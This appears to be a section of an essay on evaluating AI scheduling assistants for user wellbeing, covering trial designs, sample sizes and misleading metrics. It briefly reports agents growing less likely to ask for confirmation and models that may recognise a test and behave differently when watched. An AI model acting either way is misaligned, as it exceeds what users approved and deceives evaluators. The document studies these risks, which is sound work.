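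Some permissions should be temporary. If a user lets the assistant fill every day during the week of a product launch, the schedule should return to normal the following Monday. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) notes that existing tests of preferences reward a model for following them, but none rewards it for correctly dropping one that has lapsed. It also describes research in which routine use gradually made an agent less likely to ask for confirmation. A test could check for this by giving the assistant the same task requiring approval on the first and last days.

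These tests are easy to repeat, and *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for language models that serve people's well-being, recommends rerunning the same scenarios after each model update. Otherwise, a new release could change a user's pace overnight.

### A trial with real people

An assistant can follow the requested pace exactly and still leave its user tired, because the user may have asked for the wrong pace or the tasks may take longer than planned. Only a trial with real people can show whether following the requested pace helps them.

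One good test would compare two versions of the same assistant that both ask users the same questions about pace. One version uses the answers and has ordinary code check that the schedule includes a minimum amount of slack, while the other plans as it normally would. Asking everyone separates the benefit of following the answers from any benefit of thinking about the questions, and makes it harder for people to guess which version they have. The researchers would have to tell participants beforehand that some people's answers won't affect their schedules, and everyone should be able to override the plan or leave the trial.

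The trial should also include people who like full days. The version that follows participants' answers should give these people full days, so the trial would test whether the assistant suits its users rather than whether everyone should slow down.

| Outcome | How to measure it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Completed tasks | Original tasks finished, weighted by importance the user set beforehand | Some tasks stop mattering |
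| Overruns | Minutes worked after the planned end of the day | Work may not appear on the calendar |
| Sleep | A wrist sensor and a short diary | Illness and children also affect it |
| Time pressure | Brief ratings at random times | The busiest people may not reply |
| Later endorsement | Whether the user would choose such a week again | People get used to their schedules |

*Position* recommends opt-in follow-ups days or weeks later. To measure endorsement, the researchers could wait two weeks, then show each person an ordinary week from the trial, including what they finished and when they stopped work, and ask them to rate it. A rating given on the Friday evening of that week might mostly reflect relief that the week was over.

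Researchers should choose one main outcome before they start. With five independent outcomes and the usual 5% threshold for each, the chance of at least one false positive is $1 - 0.95^5$, or 23%. Later endorsement is a reasonable choice because it makes sense for both people who want busy days and people who want quiet ones.

### How many people would it take?

The effect may be small, so the trial should be able to detect a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. If people's weekly totals of finished tasks have a standard deviation of five, that is one task a week. With two separate groups, the number needed in each is

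$$n = \frac{2(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 7.84}{0.2^2} = 392$$

where $d$ is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from accepting a 5% chance of a false positive, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Rounding up gives about 400 people per group, or 800 in all. Microsoft's Focus Time trial of wellbeing had 25.

The trial can be much smaller if each person tries both versions, because people then serve as their own comparison. If $\rho$ is the correlation between a person's two scores, the total number needed is

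$$N = \frac{2(1-\rho)(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} = \frac{2 \times 0.4 \times 7.84}{0.2^2} \approx 157$$

for a correlation of 0.6. Someone who feels rushed with one version will often feel rushed with the other, and comparing the two scores removes much of that personal difference. With a correlation of only 0.3, the trial would need about 275 people. If a fifth of participants are likely to drop out, it should start with about 196 people instead of 157, or 490 per group instead of 392.

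In the smaller design, the first four weeks can affect the next four. Someone who has just had four quiet weeks may start the next four well rested, or may find an ordinary schedule unbearable. Half the participants should therefore start with each version, and everyone should have a break before switching. This design works well for testing endorsement, since people can compare two kinds of week they have lived through. Separate groups over six months or more would be better for finding out whether an assistant changes how full a day people think is normal.

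Colleagues complicate both designs because when one person's assistant declines a meeting, the rest of the team's day changes too. Assigning whole teams to one version helps, but people in a team tend to have similar results, so each extra teammate adds less information. With teams of eight and a correlation of 0.05 between teammates, the trial needs $1 + 7 \times 0.05 = 1.35$ times as many people, or about 530 per group.

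A trial this size still couldn't reliably show whether the assistant helps people who prefer quiet days more than people who prefer busy ones. If the two kinds of people are equally common, detecting a difference of 0.2 between the two effects takes four times as many participants, or nearly 1,600 per group.

Slack may reduce the number of finished tasks even if the study finds no statistically significant change. With 392 people per group, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.14 standard deviations, or 0.7 tasks a week in the example above. The researchers should decide in advance how large a loss would matter and check whether the results rule it out.

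### Overrides, usage and other misleading numbers

People may rarely override an assistant because they are satisfied with its schedule or because they have resigned themselves to it. Companies will still be tempted to rely on their existing records of overrides and usage instead of running a trial.

One way to test whether users who leave a plan unchanged are satisfied with it is to make changing it easier. If an override takes four taps, the company could give a random half of users a one-tap button that says "Fewer tasks today". A sharp rise in overrides in that group would show that some users had been keeping plans they didn't like. The company could also occasionally let users choose between two drafts of tomorrow's schedule, because someone who never edits a seven-task day may still usually pick the five-task draft.

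The number of overrides also depends on how much the assistant does. Suppose one assistant makes 40 changes a week and the user reverses four, while another makes ten and the user reverses two. The second has fewer overrides but a higher rate, 20% compared with 10%. Neither the count nor the rate shows how much the mistakes mattered, since wrongly cancelling a dinner is worse than moving a task by ten minutes.

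Heavy use is just as ambiguous. Someone may open the assistant 30 times a day because it is useful or because they no longer feel able to decide what to do next. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude and found a small group of users who relied on it for ordinary decisions, including "should I shower or eat first". A test that measured satisfaction by message count would rank these users as the most satisfied.

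Immediate approval can also be misleading. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with Claude that might lead people to act against their own values or give up their own judgement. When users rated these conversations, they gave a thumbs-up more often than usual. Some of those users may have wanted to hand over the decision. Others may have regretted it later, but the researchers could detect regret only if users expressed it in the same conversation.

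A planned break from the assistant would give better evidence of dependence. After two months of use, volunteers could go a week without it, keep a short diary and then choose whether to turn it back on. Slower planning during that week wouldn't prove the assistant had harmed them. Sharma and colleagues make a similar point about people who use satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars. It would be more worrying if the volunteers could no longer say which tasks mattered to them or when they wanted to stop.

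Since a calendar doesn't show how people spend their open time, at least part of the sample should also keep time diaries.

Simulated users are useful in the laboratory for delivering requests and answering the assistant's questions, but they are a poor substitute for people in the field trial. A language model can write that it is exhausted after seven tasks without having done them, slept badly or missed dinner. If it endorses the schedule two weeks later, it is only predicting what a person might say. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues likewise note that their simulated conversations can't capture slow changes such as growing dependence.

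They also warn that a model may recognise a test and behave differently. For example, it might protect an invented user's free hour but fill a real user's. With users' permission, researchers could run the same slack count on real calendars and compare it with the laboratory results.
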